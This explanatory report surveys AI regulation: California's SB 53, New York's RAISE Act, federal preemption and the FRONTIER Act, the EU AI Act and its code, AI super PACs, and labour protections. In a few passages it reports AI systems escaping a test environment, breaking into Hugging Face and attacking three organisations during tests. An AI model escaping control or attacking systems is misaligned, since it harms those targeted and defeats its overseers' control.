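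Legislators weakened SB 53 further to satisfy its opponents. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030, set the revenue threshold at $100 million and allowed penalties of up to $10 million. The final version dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million. Legislators also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and barred California's cities and counties from making their own rules on frontier models, a restriction similar to the federal limits on state laws that California would soon oppose.

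California legislators also narrowed several types of reportable incident to those that cause harm, and this less conspicuous cut may matter most. A developer that loses control of a model must tell the state if someone dies or is injured. If nobody is hurt, it generally has to report only when the model has deceived it in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. In July 2026 a sponsor of a federal bill said, in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Such an escape can reveal a serious weakness without injuring anyone, and California's law might not require the developer to report it.

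Anthropic supported SB 53. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it, although the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest cuts to the bill. Compliance looked cheap by then, because developers could put much of the required information in the system card, a document companies often publish with a new model. Groups that still opposed the bill after these cuts were probably more concerned about who would make the rules, and what a later legislature might add to them, than about the cost of complying with this bill.

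Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. In his signing statement he called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. It took effect in January 2026, and the state's first yearly summary of reported incidents is not due until January 2027, so there is little evidence yet of what the law has achieved.

### New York follows California

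New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that it be amended, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the Act imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments in March 2026, and the amended Act takes effect in January 2027.

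Most of the amendments brought New York into line with California. The two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York kept a shorter deadline for incident reports and higher penalties for repeat violations, according to the firm's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. New York also created an office that oversees developers and can write further rules.

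| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act (as amended 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; state could sue for damages | Must follow its own framework and not mislead the public | Similar to SB 53; no private lawsuits under the Act |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | None | None |
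| Disclosure | Safety protocol and audit report, with secrets removed | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Same as SB 53, plus filings on ownership |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Penalties fell steeply. California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million. In the two-firm game, a fine deters a firm only if it exceeds what the firm gains by skipping its safeguards. If a developer could earn an extra $20 million by releasing a model before finishing the tests it had promised, a $1 million fine would not stop it. Bad publicity might, and disclosure laws largely rely on it.

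The similarity between California's and New York's laws weakens the common complaint that companies cannot comply with fifty different sets of state rules. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet New York's deadline and California's ordinary one. But states also add requirements to the laws they copy. In 2026, Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which would require independent audits, a measure California had dropped a year earlier.

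### The push for one national rule

The industry's argument for a national rule is stronger for AI models than for most products. A developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so the strictest large state can in effect regulate the whole country, including people who have no vote there. A developer may also have to answer to several regulators about the same accident. Each new state law creates uncertainty, even if it turns out to resemble the others.

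*Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports an estimate by CCIA, whose members are technology companies, that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue, on the assumption that companies would adopt AI faster without state laws. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumption about how much those laws slow adoption. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131, but these covered AI of every kind, and very few concerned the safety of frontier models.

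In 2025, Congress considered preempting state AI laws through a large budget bill. The proposal would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that restricted AI, and its supporters later offered to shorten the ban to five years. It contained no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. The Senate removed it from the bill on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

President Donald Trump then pursued part of the same goal without Congress. In Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which CCIA welcomed.

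An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this point within days of Trump's order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). States seem to have agreed, since Hochul signed the RAISE Act after the order was issued, and in May 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that CCIA had asked him to veto.

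In 2024 Colorado passed an AI Act aimed at discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the Act. Before any court ruled, legislators replaced it with a law based mainly on giving people notice, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but they were probably not its only cause, because legislators had already amended the Act once.

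On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicted with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement gives an agency's view of the law and does not bind courts, but it could discourage a state that wanted to avoid another lawsuit.

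### What companies tell regulators

The FTC asked the public to comment on its proposal, as federal agencies usually do before making a rule. Critics of the AI industry fear that companies use such comments to overwhelm regulators with technical information that nobody else can check, which would be a form of regulatory capture. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea by examining the evidence that different groups cite.

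The researchers gathered 13,698 comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI that ten federal agencies had issued. They kept 2,664, mainly by excluding comments shorter than two pages and copies from mass campaigns. A language model extracted the citations, and the researchers checked its accuracy against documents they had labelled by hand. They then compared businesses with other commenters, adjusting for comment length.

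Businesses cited fewer sources than every other kind of organisation. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited two to three times as many laws and government documents as the businesses did. Businesses were no more likely than others to cite their own work. Of the 779 commenters, 38 produced more than half of the self-citations, and more of those 38 were civil society groups than businesses.

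Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are probably not how industry captures AI regulators. This result is useful but narrow, because a company can fill a comment with its own figures without citing anything, or lobby officials in private. In 1973, plastics manufacturers had an advantage over regulators because they kept a cancer study to themselves. Counting citations would not have revealed it. Tran and colleagues also suggest that the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking" may be a way to delay regulation. Their data are consistent with this but cannot show what the companies intended.

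An agency's citation of a comment also does not show that the comment had any influence. Tran and colleagues describe an earlier study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the rule's binding text. Agencies often cited well-resourced groups while rejecting their advice, perhaps to protect themselves against lawsuits.

### The FRONTIER Act

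Congress returned to preemption in June 2026. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) describes talks on a package that would block state AI regulation for three years. In return, Congress would pass bills that many legislators wanted for other reasons, on children's online safety, AI imitations of real people and age checks. Free speech groups objected to the online safety measures.

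The other proposal, a draft published by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered federal rules on AI itself and would have stopped states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's safety rules closely followed those in California, New York and Illinois. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

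On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of the frontier rules as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with two more sponsors from each party. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels of developer, and each level has all the duties of the one below it. The revenue and spending figures cover the previous three years.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties added |
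|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model; incident reports |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published safety framework; yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

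The bill revived much of what California had given up. It required audits. It also let the government halt a model, going further than SB 1047, which required developers to be able to shut down their own models. If an outside verifier found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on new evidence. The developer could challenge the order, and the secretary would have to justify it.

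The bill also set higher penalties: a developer could owe up to $1 million a day for each violation, and defying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day. It counted the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control as a reportable incident even if no one was hurt.

In exchange, states could no longer impose new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of such laws. States could still apply their general laws, protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. The ban was narrower than the one in the June draft, which covered any law aimed specifically at model development, but it no longer expired after three years.

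In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed some of the revisions but objected that state rules would stop applying as soon as the bill became law, while the market for outside verifiers would take years to develop. The group also complained that whistleblowers had no way to report violations and that developers would decide for themselves whether a risky model's benefits justified its release. The timing problem is the most serious of these and the easiest to fix, since Congress could keep each state rule in force until its federal replacement was working.

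Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

### Two AI lobbies in one election

By then AI companies and investors were spending heavily on opposite sides of the November elections. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates. One network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a large venture capital firm, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also major donors. The rival network, Public First, campaigns for stronger safeguards and receives substantial support from Anthropic.

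Estimates of AI super PAC spending vary with what they include. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker that counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. But Leading the Future alone began with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million, which implies that it spent nearly $80 million. A count limited to congressional seats leaves out state elections and running costs, and an opening balance may include money that donors had only promised. Because the figures measure different things, they should not be added together or treated as competing estimates.

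The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a congressional seat in New York City, where Alex Bores, a state legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million to help him, together more than a quarter of the tracker's national total. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future defeated a prominent opponent but did not get a friendlier candidate. Its spending may still have made other legislators more cautious about sponsoring AI laws.

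In November two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". *Fortune* found that most Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races had lost. On election day, voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

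A super PAC can report a high success rate even if its money changes no votes, because it chooses whom to support. If it backs sixteen candidates who each have a 95 per cent chance of winning and four who have an even chance, it can expect about seventeen of the twenty to win, a success rate of 86 per cent. Leading the Future put most of its general election spending into safe seats, according to *WIRED*. Such spending may win the gratitude of people who are almost certain to be in Congress, but their victories are not evidence that voters support the group's views on AI. Close races are a better test, although candidates may also win or lose those for reasons unrelated to AI.

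The split between the two networks shows that the industry has no single position. Anthropic's support for regulation has led some critics to suspect it of trying to raise smaller competitors' costs. The laws it has supported fit that theory poorly, since SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from its heaviest duties. A rule could still favour Anthropic over large rivals if Anthropic already does more of what the rule requires. Andreessen and Horowitz oppose such laws even though they invest in many start-ups that the laws would barely affect. They may expect legislators to lower the thresholds later, or they may doubt that such laws do any good.

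### From a ceiling to a floor

Democrats won control of the House in November. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act that replaced the ceiling with "floor preemption", which would leave more protective state laws in force. Trahan had not published the full text by the end of the month.

How much this changes will depend on the wording. If the final Act gave developers 15 days to report an incident, as the June draft did, New York's 72-hour deadline would clearly survive, but the Act would override a state deadline of 30 days. The comparison would be harder if a state required faster reports than the federal law but covered fewer kinds of incident, because a court would have to decide whether to compare the two laws as a whole or clause by clause. A state could also require a developer to publish so much about its defences that it helped an attacker, and the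 state and federal governments could then each claim that their own law offered better protection.

A federal floor would give companies such as CCIA's members little of what they wanted from preemption, because states could still set stricter rules that differed from one another. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the original bill. A company that already meets high standards might still welcome a floor, since it would bind competitors in every state. But Trump has told his attorney general to challenge state AI laws, and a floor would need either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

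The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. New York's law takes effect the same week.

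## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union (EU) already has a single AI law for its whole market, which is what many American AI companies want from Congress for theirs. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, with duties that start in stages, and it covers foreign companies that sell AI in any of the 27 member countries. Companies and some governments tried to narrow the Act before it passed. The argument then moved to the code of practice that explains how to comply, and later to when the remaining duties would start.

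### What the Act requires

The Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk. According to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these include stand-alone systems for recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and safety components in products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Before selling software that ranks job applicants, for example, a company must manage the software's risks, check its data for bias, protect it against attack and assess whether it meets the rules.

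Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate duties that apply whatever people use the models for. Under Article 53, a developer must keep technical records for regulators, give useful information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of free, open models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk", a risk that could spread widely and seriously damage public health, safety or society.

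Article 55 adds heavier duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce any risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

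### The campaign to exempt general-purpose models

In June 2023 the European Parliament backed duties for developers of foundation models, then the usual term for general-purpose models. The chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft travelled to Europe to lobby against strict rules. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 78 per cent of senior European Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. That figure does not show how much influence the meetings had, and the group thought two European start-ups, France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha, had been decisive.

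Mistral had put Cédric O, a former French digital minister, in charge of its relations with the EU. According to Social Europe, O played a key part in persuading the French government to oppose rules for foundation models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy agreed on a joint paper, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023). The three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for these models and said the Act should regulate uses of AI, not the technology.

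Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, made the same case in a statement that Willison quotes. Mensch compared a model to the programming language C, which people can use to write malicious software. Governments ban the malware but not C, and Mensch thinks they should treat models the same way. The argument is reasonable for most harms, since the same model can help a doctor or a fraudster. But C does nothing until somebody writes a program in it, whereas a model already has abilities that its developer created and can test. A small company that builds a product on the model usually cannot inspect the training or correct a dangerous ability. If the law regulated only uses, that company would have duties that only the developer could meet.

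The three governments were also protecting national companies. Testing and paperwork cost a start-up more per customer than they cost Google, so Mistral had reason to fear rules that required them. Google and Microsoft also lobbied against the rules, even though such rules could have put their smaller rivals at a disadvantage. The national interest was less clear because Mistral was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*.

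Negotiators agreed in December 2023 on the two levels of duty now in the Act. The three governments did not get their exemption, but codes of practice became the main way for developers to show compliance. Corporate Europe Observatory and two allied groups complained that the Act "largely exempted" general-purpose AI. This is roughly true of smaller models, whose developers mostly have to provide documentation. It is wrong about the most powerful models, because the Act legally requires testing that the joint paper would have left to self-regulation.

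### Who wrote the code, and who signed it

The Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks but does not explain how. Independent experts wrote a code of practice to fill the gap, after consulting companies, campaigners and others. It has one chapter on transparency, one on copyright, and one on safety and security that applies only to the most advanced models. *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the experts missed their deadline of 2 May 2025. The code came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began.

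Critics say that the delay came with concessions. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) cites an analysis that describes each draft as weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional. A report by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, summarised in Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*, found that large technology companies had "structural advantages from early on in the process". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, presented the industry's role as a strength, calling the code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs" in a statement quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

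Both sides therefore agree that companies helped shape the code. Chemical manufacturers had likewise helped write the inspection rules of the chemical weapons treaty, which made them willing to accept inspections. The AI companies' involvement may have had the same effect, but it may also have narrowed the code.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories expected lighter scrutiny. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and prove in some other way that it does.

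About 26 companies signed the code at the start, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed. Both had fought binding rules two years earlier but were willing to follow a code their industry had helped shape.

Meta refused to sign any of the code. According to Euronews (2025), the company said the code would hold back innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path". TechInformed reported that Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest as "overreach", and that no Chinese company had signed. xAI's choice suggests that it objected to the provisions on disclosure and copyright, since it accepted the chapter with the most demanding tests. The US government also objected, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

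### The digital omnibus

In July 2025 a group of European companies, including Lufthansa, asked the EU for a two-year pause on the AI Act's rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. In an open letter reported by Sifted, they blamed "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" for endangering Europe's competitiveness. The duties for general-purpose models began on time that August, but the companies got much of what they wanted on high-risk uses.

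The Commission published its proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, in November 2025. An omnibus is a bill that changes several laws at once. The Commission wanted to delay the high-risk duties until technical standards and other support were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. Parliament and the national governments replaced this with fixed dates. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the duties can no longer start earlier if the standards are ready.

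Parliament approved the changes on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. They became law on 27 July, six days before the first duties for high-risk AI systems would have started.

| Rule | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
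| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay can last longer than the table shows. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms that if a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start, it may keep selling that type without complying, as long as the design does not change significantly. Many software makers will lose this protection quickly because they revise their products often, but a manufacturer of machines with a stable design could keep it for years.

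The omnibus also lightened some duties. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure that it is sufficient. A narrower definition of "safety component" excludes AI that only adds convenience or improves performance. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machines.

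Legislators used a bill meant to relieve companies to ban AI tools that make manipulated sexual images. The ban followed a scandal centred on X's AI tool, Grok. In January 2026 the Commission had opened an investigation into X under another law after such images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

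### The case for simplifying

Supporters of the omnibus say that it repairs real faults. The Act sets broad requirements and leaves the detail to technical standards. A company that meets an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. These standards were late, and several countries had not set up the authorities meant to supervise the rules. The maker of a recruitment system would have had to guess which tests would satisfy a regulator, possibly before that regulator had been set up, and perhaps repeat the work when the standard appeared. According to the 2026 regulation, compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Some manufacturers also faced similar requirements under both the AI Act and older product safety laws.

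The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* places the bill among ten packages that simplify laws on subjects from farming to chemicals, following two reports on Europe's weak competitiveness. AI companies' lobbying therefore cannot fully explain the bill.

Late standards are a convincing reason to delay the law, but they do not explain why legislators also loosened the duty on staff training and narrowed a definition. Companies also have an incentive to slow the standards, because they help write them and benefit when late standards postpone the law. Nobody has shown that they slowed the work deliberately.

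### Counting capture in the news

Birhane and colleagues see the calls for simplification as part of a wider pattern of regulatory capture. They listed 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, private meetings, hiring former officials, ignoring existing laws and exaggerating what a technology can do. They then found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

The researchers drew 25 articles at random from about 100 that experts had collected while discussing capture. For the other 75, they searched Google News for coverage of AI policy around the final negotiations on the AI Act and three international AI summits, between October 2023 and March 2025. The search returned 24,629 results. They kept only articles from Reuters, which an earlier ranking had rated the most reliable source, and filtered the titles by keyword and then by hand, which left 181. They sampled 75 of these across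 the three periods.

Two researchers read each article separately and marked the mechanisms they saw. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and agreed on none for 35. The pairs then discussed their differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. The low initial agreement shows how much judgement the categories require, even from people who helped design them.

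The source of the articles also affected the results. The experts' collection averaged 3.2 instances per article, compared with 2.3 for Reuters. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the experts' articles but only 3 per cent of Reuters articles. This gap may reflect what the experts found interesting, or how rarely a news agency describes lobbying in a short report.

Birhane and colleagues caution that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and that their results cannot show whether any mechanism changed a law. The figure of 249 counts descriptions in a chosen set of articles. Their call for policymakers to treat capture as an emergency goes further than this evidence supports.

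The method also has trouble distinguishing sincere objections from lobbying. The researchers treated complaints about "red tape", including talk of "simplification", as a narrative used to justify capture. But an official who wanted to delay the Act because the standards really were late could sound the same as one repeating a lobbyist's arguments. The sample ends in March 2025, before the final code and the omnibus, so it cannot show whether those reflected sincere objections or capture. The list of mechanisms is more useful as a guide for investigators, who could check each one against meeting records and successive drafts.

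### Enforcement begins

On 2 August 2026, less than a week after the omnibus took effect, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, whereas California's limit is $1 million per violation.

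The omnibus strengthened enforcement in one respect, by making the European Commission's AI Office the supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms. However, the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its first choice and reserves its formal powers for cases that dialogue does not resolve.

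The first such case may be close. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic later said that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during tests. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

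Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research or development before putting them on the market. Yet Article 55 requires developers to address systemic risks from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. The outcome may depend on whether the models were already on sale when they escaped, or on whether the Commission can show that poor risk assessment for a released model contributed to the breach.

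A broad reading of the exemption would leave a serious gap. No customer was using the models in these tests, so a law limited to applications, as France, Germany and Italy proposed in 2023, would hardly have covered them. Both companies disclosed the breaches themselves, and a heavy fine could make others slower to do so. Both had also signed the code's safety chapter. The Commission still questioned them, but having signed could reduce any fine.

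## AI at work: the Hollywood strikes and the platform work convention

The EU's AI Act mostly binds companies that build or sell AI. Workers have also tried to limit how their own employers use it. Hollywood's writers and actors won limits in 2023 by going on strike. Their contracts took effect quickly but cover only one American industry. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted a treaty on work that people get through apps. It is open to 187 countries but cannot bind any of them before June 2027.

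### The 2023 strikes

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, negotiates a joint contract with an alliance of producers that includes all the major studios. If only one studio limited its use of AI, it might pay more for scripts than its rivals, but a joint contract puts the same limits on all of them.

In 2023 the Writers Guild of America proposed contract terms that would bar studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts, giving writers AI output as source material, or training AI on scripts written under the contract. The second limit concerned pay and credit. A writer who adapts or rewrites existing material usually earns less than one who writes an original script, so a studio could have generated a rough draft cheaply and hired a writer to "adapt" it. The studios rejected all three limits and offered an annual meeting to discuss new technology.

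The writers walked out on 2 May, and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, followed on 14 July. Actors worried about digital replicas, computer-made copies of a performer's face, body or voice. The union wanted studios to get a performer's consent and pay for each use. The studios said their offer included consent, but the union's chief negotiator said it would let a studio scan a background actor, pay for one day's work and use the scan for ever. The studios denied this and said they could use the scan only in the film they had hired the actor for.

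The writers were on strike for 148 days and the actors for 118. The writers' strike lasted all summer and squeezed production schedules, according to KPBS's *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* (2026). Common estimates put the cost of the two strikes to the wider economy at $5 billion or more. The dispute over AI accounts for only part of that cost, because both unions were also striking over streaming pay, and the writers over the number of writers a series had to employ.

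### What the studios agreed to

The writers' contract says that AI cannot be a "writer" and that its output is not literary material, as DLA Piper (2023) explains. Suppose a full script pays $100,000 and a rewrite pays $30,000. A studio may generate drafts with AI, but if it gives one to a writer to rewrite, it must still pay the full $100,000, and the writer does not share the credit. Writers may use AI if the studio consents, but the studio cannot require them to. The studio must also tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI.

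The actors' contract requires the studio to get an actor's consent to a reasonably specific description of how it will use a replica. If the studio makes the replica during a job, it pays for the days the actor would otherwise have worked. An actor on $1,200 a day whose replica performs three days' worth of scenes earns $3,600. If the studio builds a replica from old footage, it must agree on a price with the actor. The studio cannot count replicas of background actors toward the minimum number of background jobs the contract guarantees.

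Neither union got everything it wanted. The writers did not get a ban on training AI with their scripts, and their guild only reserved its right to argue that such training is illegal. The actors did not get a ban on synthetic performers, which are computer-made characters that do not copy any one person. Studios must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain before using one in place of a human. The right to refuse consent also protects an unknown actor less than a star, since a studio can give a small part to someone else who will sign. This may be one reason 78 per cent of voting actors approved their contract, compared with 99 per cent of writers.

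### Enforcement, and the contract of 2026

A union can go to arbitration if it thinks a studio has broken the contract. Most such disputes stay private, so there is little public evidence of how well the AI terms work. The disclosure rule looks especially hard to enforce, because a writer who receives a two-page outline has no reliable way to tell whether an executive or a chatbot wrote it.

The contracts also do not bind AI companies. In December 2024 the WGA complained to the studios that AI developers had trained models on writers' scripts and that the studios, which own the copyrights, had done nothing about it. Disney and Universal sued the image-generation company Midjourney in June 2025, but they were protecting their own property, and nothing in the 2023 contract entitles writers to a share of any damages.

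A dispute in video games, which have a separate contract, showed that requiring consent can protect the performer whose voice is copied without protecting other actors who might have had the job. In May 2025 SAG-AFTRA complained to the US labour board that a subsidiary of Epic Games had used AI to voice Darth Vader in *Fortnite* without bargaining over it. The family of James Earl Jones, the character's original voice, had agreed to the use.

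The writers' next negotiation took three weeks, and insiders called the talks "way more productive" than in 2023, according to TheWrap's *WGA, AMPTP Make Tentative Agreement Official*. The WGA (2026) reported that 90 per cent of voting members approved the contract, which the guild's president said they had won despite a shrinking industry and runaway healthcare costs. The main gain was money for the health plan, and the 2023 terms on AI stayed in force.

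Two additions give the guild more information about how studios use AI and require a studio to meet the guild before licensing writers' work to train a commercial AI system. TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* reports that the guild could negotiate payment at that meeting, but that the studios refused to set a rate in advance because none was about to sign such a deal. Disney's partnership with OpenAI had recently collapsed. The new requirement is more useful than the meetings the studios offered in 2023, after which the writers walked out, because it applies before a specific sale. However, a studio can still refuse to pay.

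The writers' contract runs until May 2030, a year longer than usual, and the studios had pushed for the extra time. This delays the writers' next chance to strike over AI. The writers also settled before the actors' and directors' contracts expired on 30 June, so they gave up the possibility of another joint strike.

### A treaty by vote

The treaty covers people who are much harder to organise. Under the treaty, a digital labour platform uses automated systems to organise or facilitate paid work for customers. The familiar examples are ride-hailing and food delivery, but platform workers also label data and moderate content. The World Bank estimates that there are between 154 million and 435 million such workers, according to GMA Network's *UN labor organization sets first global standards for gig workers*. The article also cites a survey in which American platform workers earned a median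 of $5.12 an hour after expenses, about 30 per cent below the federal minimum wage.

Platforms rely heavily on algorithmic management, the use of automated systems to assign work and to monitor, pay, discipline or dismiss workers. They also classify most of these workers as self-employed, which in many countries excludes them from the minimum wage and much of labour law.

Each ILO member sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the annual conference, and all four vote independently. A treaty, which the ILO calls a convention, needs two-thirds of the votes to pass. Employers hold only a quarter, so they cannot block a convention alone. If every delegate voted, employers would need about a sixth of the governments to join them.

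Workers cannot simply outvote employers either, because a convention binds only the countries that ratify it. A British employer delegate wrote in Chambers' *Shaping the future of work* that there is no point in adopting a text that governments will not ratify. Employers' delegates therefore lobbied their own governments in Geneva about wording they thought would cause trouble at home.

A 2022 meeting of experts on platform work ended without conclusions, and the next year the ILO's governing body put the subject on the conference agenda over employers' opposition. In June 2025 employers and some governments, including those of the United States, India and Switzerland, opposed binding standards (Human Rights Watch, 2025). They were outvoted, but the conference got through only about 15 per cent of the proposed text, according to the World Employment Confederation's *International Labour Conference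 2025* (2025). The confederation, which represents staffing agencies, also reported that the employers' group welcomed the move towards a convention of broad principles with little detail.

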